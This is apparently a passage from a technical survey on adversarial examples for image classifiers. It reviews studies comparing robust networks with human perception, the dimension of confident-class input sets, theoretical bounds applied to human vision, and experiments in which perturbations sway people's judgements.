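The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that pictures like these were most of the evidence for the claim that robust networks see as people do, and called for careful tests with human subjects. Later experiments have used robust networks to make perturbations that sway people's judgements. This suggests that people and networks share some features, though they could still draw the boundaries between classes in different places.

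Reznik and colleagues looked for such differences by pairing four robust ImageNet networks. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently labelled differently. The search produced 1,008 pictures from eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships. Sixty people each chose between the two labels for some of the pictures, and each picture received ten judgements.

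Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time, so people largely agreed about what the pictures showed. Even on pictures where all ten participants agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The experiment's design partly explains this result. The two networks being compared give opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one of them matches any person's choice. The four networks must therefore average about 50%, however good they are. Reznik and colleagues point out that a single network with human-like boundaries could still have scored above 85%, with the others scoring lower, but none of the four came close.

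This constraint does not apply to seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. The pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. These results are consistent with the measured robustness, because the generated pictures lie outside the small neighbourhoods of photographs that adversarial training covers.

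### Everything a network confidently calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues went further from photographs and considered the whole cube. For each class c, they define a network's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with high confidence:

{ x in the cube such that p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c. They propose that adversarial perturbations exist because these sets have far too many dimensions. If the "cat" set nearly fills the cube, any picture of a dog must be close to it.

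To sample the set, they started from random static, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient of ln p(c | x) uphill until p(c | x) passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples this way and estimated the number of dimensions by two methods.

The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples' variation is spread over different directions. If λ_1, …, λ_D are the variances along the principal directions, it equals

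(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give about 2.2.

The *two-nearest-neighbour* method compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than m times the first with probability m^(−d). So the second neighbour is at least 1% further away than the first for 82% of samples in 20 dimensions, but for only 0.7% in 500. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d, so its results for high-dimensional sets are only lower bounds.

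| CIFAR-10 images of one class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The full space has 3,072 dimensions. The contrast is even larger on ImageNet, where the full space has 150,528 dimensions. An ordinary network's participation ratio there was over 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs of a class.

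To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues calculate how far a random point of the cube lies from a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. Two random points of the cube have an average squared difference of 1/6 along each direction. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, so these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches out to about R, the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance is therefore approximately

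(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

In their example the radii lie between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The squared distance is then about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 11 for one with all 3,072. (The paper gives about 50 for the second case, but its formula gives 11.)

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets, and searches for a sample in lower-dimensional sets tended to end farther from the starting static. The average squared distance from the static to the sample was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

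### What the measured dimension depends on

Strictly speaking, these sets have the same dimension in every network, whether robust or ordinary. Because p(c | x) changes continuously with x, each set contains a small ball around every one of its points. The ball has 3,072 dimensions, so the set does too.

The set of pictures that people call "cat" also has full dimension, because someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a tiny change to any of the 3,072 values. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, not everything that people would accept as a cat.

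The ellipsoid formula also shows that a set can have full dimension and still be far away. A ball of radius 5 that spans all 3,072 dimensions has an expected squared distance of about 310. The short distance in the earlier example depends on the large radii, which Salvatore and colleagues chose to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's set.

The participation ratio differs between networks because it describes the spread of the samples, which depends partly on where the search began. A million images of unmodified static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the ordinary network. That network's samples barely moved before reaching 90% confidence, so they kept the spread of the static. Its high participation ratio therefore mostly reflects how short that distance was.

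A simple model shows how distance alone can lower the participation ratio. Suppose that each sample is its starting static plus a random displacement, and that every displacement lies along the same ten directions. The ratio is about 3,058 when the average squared length of the displacement is 1, about 1,180 when it is 20, and 122 when it is 100.

Real searches are more complicated than this model, and the ratio depends on more than distance. Moving every sample the same distance in the same direction would leave all the variances unchanged. The fall to about 250 for the most robust networks therefore also shows that the search moved different images of static towards a limited number of shared patterns.

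Starting the searches from something other than static would be one way to separate the two effects. An appendix reports distances, but not dimensions, for searches that began from photographs. These distances were slightly shorter than those from static and strongly correlated with them. For an ordinary network, samples that started from photographs would hardly move, so their participation ratio should stay close to that of the photographs. The gap between 3,060 and 10 would then nearly disappear, even though the network and its "cat" set were the same. The two-nearest-neighbour method doesn't settle the matter either, since its estimates were still rising at a million samples.

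The correlation across 18 networks is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because robust accuracy, search distance and measured dimension would tend to be correlated even if dimension had no causal effect. The experiment does show that an ordinary network has confident "cat" inputs close to practically any image of static. Those inputs may fill only a small part of the cube, just as errors in the two-spheres problem are rare but lie close to nearly every point.

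### CLIP and a prompt without meaning

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurements on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. It can be used to classify a picture by finding the description that matches it best. Earlier work had found adversarial perturbations for CLIP.

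The CLIP experiments required a cosine of at least 0.6 instead of a probability above 0.9. For small images and the prompt "a photo of a cat", the participation ratio was about 2,650 out of 3,072. At CLIP's full resolution, with prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", it exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528. A string of random letters gave nearly the same result, and all the samples looked like static.

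The threshold is very strict, since photographs that fit a simple prompt typically reach a cosine of only about 0.3, and static reaches about 0.25. The "bedroom" set therefore leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms and contains mostly inputs that only a deliberate search would find. These inputs are a weakness because CLIP scores static found this way higher for "bedroom" than any normal photograph of one. But the result for the meaningless prompt suggests that the measured dimension has little to do with the concept in the text, as one would expect if the starting static determined most of the spread.

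### The few recognisable samples

Most samples from robust networks also look like noise. But for a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, Salvatore and colleagues show samples that people can recognise as a horse (participation ratio 140), a dog (133) and a deer (80). A network with a robust accuracy of 60.04% produced a recognisable dog (307) and horse (289). A third network, with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, produced nothing recognisable, and its lowest participation ratio was 1,397. On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks showed textures and parts of objects.

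Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks begin to match human perception as the dimension of their sets approaches that of photographs. The samples fit that view, but they also fit the simpler account based on sensitivity. If a network responds only to large, visible patterns, the search has to make large changes that add those patterns to every image. The samples then vary mainly along a few shared directions, which lowers the participation ratio, and they start to look like the class.

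The resemblance is far from complete even in the best networks. The main directions in which their samples vary overlap with those of photographs only slightly more than random directions would. Natural images vary much more in broad shapes than in fine detail, and samples from robust networks move towards that balance without reaching it. The searches also failed entirely for the horse class on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and for the dog class on another highly robust network, so the results for each of these networks lack one of the classes most likely to give recognisable samples.

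## People as classifiers: what small changes do to human judgement

A person who labels pictures is a classifier, so any theorem about all classifiers applies to people, including Fawzi and colleagues' bound for generated pictures. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a bound that assumes nothing about where pictures come from and applied it to human vision.

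### A few hundred values out of 150,528

Take all pictures of n × n pixels with h colour values per pixel, where each value has a finite number of brightness levels. Dai and Gifford call a class *interesting* if it isn't empty and holds at most half of these pictures, which excludes at most one class. They prove that, for any classifier and any c > 0, less than a share 2·exp(−2c²) of an interesting class is safe from changes to

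2 + c·n·√h

of the values. For colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels and c = 1.5, this means that about 2.2% at most are safe from changes to 584 of the 150,528 values.

The proof turns the pictures into a graph by linking any two that differ in exactly one value, so the number of steps between two pictures is their ℓ0 distance. Suppose that 2.2% of a class were safe from 584 changes. Every picture within 584 steps of a safe one would then belong to the class. But an isoperimetric theorem for such graphs implies that expanding a set by 584 steps makes it at least 45 times as large, as long as the expanded set fills no more than half of the graph. The expanded set would be larger than the class that contains it, which is impossible.

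The toy classifier that sorts pictures by average brightness comes fairly close to this limit. For random pictures of this size, the sum of the values has a standard deviation of about 112, and changing one value moves the sum by at most 1. For about half of all pictures, therefore, 75 changes can't alter the label. The theorem rules out keeping half of an interesting class safe from 325 changes, which is about four times as many. Both numbers grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays about the same at any resolution, even though the number of values grows like n².

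A second theorem covers the ℓ2 norm. With the usual 256 brightness levels, a perturbation of length about 6, or 4/255 per value, can change the label of at least 97.8% of the images in an interesting class.

### A person in a room

To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a room with a person, a monitor and a list of labels. The person gives each picture one label or none. A computer stores each answer and repeats it if the same picture comes back, so the whole system is a classifier in the strict sense. If the person leaves static unlabelled, more than half of all pictures go unlabelled, and the labelled ones together form an interesting class. For about 98% of the labelled pictures, changing at most 584 values is then enough to produce a picture the person would not label.

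Reversing such a change makes a meaningless picture meaningful, so a few hundred values can be enough to give a picture its meaning. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which people recognise whether it lies over a photograph or over static. A line across an n × n picture covers about n of its n² pixels, so the drawing is small in the ℓ0 norm. It isn't necessarily small in the ℓ2 norm, since switching 584 values from black to white gives a length of about 24. Unlike most perturbations that fool ordinary networks, the drawing easily passes the viewing test for semantic content.

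The argument's main weakness is that it counts every possible picture equally, and nearly all of them are random static. Even most pictures that a person would label are probably static with just enough structure to suggest an object, because there are far more ways to fill in noise around a drawing than to make a clean photograph. Removing a few lines can make such a picture meaningless. In a sharp photograph of a dog, 584 values cover a patch of only about 14 × 14 pixels, which would rarely hide the dog. Every photograph ever taken could belong to the safe 2.2%, so the theorem doesn't settle whether small changes can alter people's labels for photographs.

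### When the label should have changed

If a small change alters what people see in a picture, a good classifier should change its label too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to only 20 pixels, while overly robust networks still label it "3". In an example from *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018), changing one pixel makes a 6 look like a 5.

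Let ε*(x) be the length of the shortest change that makes people label the picture x differently. A network that keeps its label for all changes up to some length greater than ε*(x) must be wrong about at least one picture within that distance. If it keeps its label only up to a length shorter than ε*(x), a longer change may still fool it even though people would not change their label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length left the bird easy to recognise, so no single ℓ2 limit can treat both changes correctly.

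A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as classification. If a measure always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone could classify a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

To measure how often small changes alter the label people give a digit, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test digits for each norm. For each digit, a program searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. The researchers also made some changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label.

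| Change | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then tested a network with certificates for 87% of test digits at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. People had kept the original label for similar shares of these digits (63% and 12%), as one would expect if the network nearly always kept its old label. The certificates are valid, but they guarantee the old label even for pictures that now show another digit. Other robust accuracies for MNIST at this limit, including the exact ones, should be read with the same caution.

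More robust networks disagreed with people more often. Even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones. Jacobsen (2019) had also reported, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, that training for robustness within a norm limit makes the problem worse.

Ordinary networks have the same weakness if the change can be any size. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an ImageNet network that can run in reverse. It converts a picture into 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the label. The researchers combined one photograph's scores with the other numbers from a second photograph and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as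 the first.

The network was about as accurate as a standard one, and a gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the effect to the usual training loss, which does not train a network to use all the evidence about a class when some of it is enough to predict the label.

### Mistakes after a brief glimpse

Researchers can't calculate how a person's answer depends on each pixel, so they design perturbations to fool networks and test whether these also affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* describes an attack on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. They were visible, but people with enough time could still tell what the picture showed.

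Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random black-and-white patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, to stop people from processing the picture after it disappeared. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the pictures. The flipped perturbations kept their size and texture but changed two test networks' labels for fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

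People made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average increase of 4 to 9 percentage points from the same data. The effect varied between people. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbations.

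Showing people a picture only briefly makes the effect of a small perturbation measurable. Suppose a person's impression of a dog picture is a score plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers "dog" if the total is positive. With plenty of time to look, the score might be 3, and a perturbation that lowers it by 0.25 raises the error rate from 0.13% to 0.30%. After a glimpse, the score might be only 1, and the same perturbation raises the error rate from 16% to 23%.

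The control is imperfect because an upright perturbation lines up with the edges and textures of its picture, so it may hide important details that a flipped one leaves visible. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, error rates were 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% in the control condition. Hidden details may therefore explain part of the original effect, but they can't easily explain the shift in people's choices when both available labels were wrong.

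### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given to an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns or static that a network confidently labels as an object, rather than perturbed photographs. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and chose the network's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on display, 88% of participants matched the network more often than expected by chance.

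Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the 88% figure says little about how strongly people and networks agree. Chance is one match in 48, so a person who matched the network on two images and disagreed on 46 counted as agreeing with it. By this method, even blindfolded participants would show about 45% agreement. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on more than half of the images. The average agreement in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, as Dujmović and colleagues calculated it, was more modest:

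| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, nine wrong labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
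| Objects in three dimensions, two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The perturbed digits are closest to the usual kind of adversarial example. If a 4 had been altered so that a network labelled it "7", people couldn't answer "4" and had to pick the most likely mistake from the other nine digits. They chose the network's label slightly more often than chance, but this doesn't mean that the 4 looked like a 7. The patches on photographs produced much higher agreement with the network, perhaps because they sometimes look like miniature versions of the target object.

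Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments. When the alternative labels shared obvious features with the pattern, such as an orange curve, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. For new static images made to fool two networks, agreement was no better than chance overall and not significantly better for any single image. In another experiment, people rarely chose the networks' label when the alternatives were plausible, even for patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way.

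Zhou and Firestone showed that people can often find something in an image that fits the network's label. But people's agreement with the network depends heavily on which images and alternative labels the experimenter offers, and much of it seems to come from educated guesses based on colour and simple shapes.

### Small biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perception more directly than by asking people for guesses about a machine. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments.

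In the first experiment, both versions of the image showed a cat, but the attack had raised the networks' "cat" score for one and lowered it for the other. People chose the version with the raised score 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, but the attack may have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. The next experiment used photographs without cats and compared a "cat" perturbation with its mirror image. The bias towards the "cat" perturbation was 5 to 7 points, though people might have been choosing the more distorted picture.

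The third experiment avoids both problems. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers changed with the question, again with a bias of 5 to 7 points, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or more distorted picture.

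These results are good evidence that perturbations from ordinary networks carry some information about the target class that people can use, even if they see only noise. But the amount is tiny. In the third experiment, with changes of at most 2, people chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time, while a network not used in the attack did so 85.3% of the time.

A bias this small can arise without the picture looking like a cat to anyone. If the random variation in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.05 towards one version is enough for people to choose it 52% of the time. For clear photographs judged one at a time, with a score of 3 in the earlier example, the same shift would cause about one extra mistake in 4,000. In a separate test, people made relatively few errors when classifying single altered pictures, even with changes of up to 16.

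People tended to find perturbations from vision transformers more like the target class than those from convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people had a weak tendency to choose the version whose perturbation had stronger edges. The transformers also relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional networks did.

Veerabadran and colleagues include most of the researchers from the earlier study of brief viewing, and their first experiment reuses that study's data. The later experiments support the same conclusion with new participants and smaller changes, but they aren't an independent replication.

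### Changes that most people see

Perturbations from robust networks affect people far more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used them to alter 224 × 224-pixel photographs. Online, 119 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

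The most effective network had been trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 3. When images were changed with untargeted perturbations of length 30 made using this network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Targeted perturbations of this length led people to choose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of this size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, didn't work either.

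The original picture didn't need to show an animal. Targeted perturbations worked 55% of the time on miscellaneous photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time on static. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the effect of untargeted perturbations, so that effect doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse.

A perturbation of length 30 is small by some comparisons and large by others. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise of this length doesn't stop people from recognising objects, and that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is five times the usual limit for robust ImageNet networks. An attacker can also use the same length to turn 300 pixels from black to white, which is enough for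 a line drawing. The pineapple that replaced the goldfinch needed a perturbation of length only 19.

These results come much closer to showing a changed percept than a bias of a few percentage points does. The intended animal became the most likely answer, which a slight bias wouldn't achieve for a clear photograph of something else. A forced choice still can't fully establish what people saw, because someone who sees a dog with frog-like skin has to answer either "dog" or "frog".

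People who see an altered image differently aren't necessarily mistaken. If most people call an altered dog photograph a frog, it may now be a picture of a frog, and a network that still labels it "dog" is then wrong. We need some other standard to say that people are wrong. Participants in the study of brief viewing did make mistakes when judged against the answers people gave without a time limit. The perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues may instead have changed the correct label.

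### Do people have small perturbations of their own?

A small change can clearly alter the label a person gives to some pictures, such as the 6 that becomes a 5 and the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that human raters misread. The evidence is much weaker for large, clear photographs. Carlini and Wagner needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 0.32 to change an undefended ImageNet network's label, about a hundredth of the length Gaziv and colleagues used on people.

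This comparison favours people, because the attackers had the network's gradients, which nobody can obtain for a person. An attack through a substitute network can miss weaknesses that the substitute lacks, such as those Nakkiran's perturbations exploited. Robust networks may also be poor substitutes, since Reznik and colleagues found in 2026 that they often disagree with people about unusual pictures.

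*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives two possible explanations for why people with enough time resist these perturbations. Feedback connections in the brain, which most image networks lack, may make people more robust when they have time to look. Or people may be as vulnerable as networks, but to different perturbations that attacks on networks don't find. Gaziv and colleagues also treat their success rates as lower bounds and don't know whether every picture has a nearby version that people would label differently.

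Proving that people are robust would require a lower bound on r(x) for human viewers. Randomized smoothing could provide a similar bound, because it requires only a classifier's answers. Suppose someone labels 1,000 copies of a dog photograph, each with random noise of length 30, and answers "dog" every time. We could then be 99.9% confident that no perturbation shorter than about 0.19 would change that person's majority answer over noisy copies. This guarantee wouldn't cover the person's answer to the clean photograph, and 0.19 is less than a hundredth of the length at which researchers have reliably changed people's answers.
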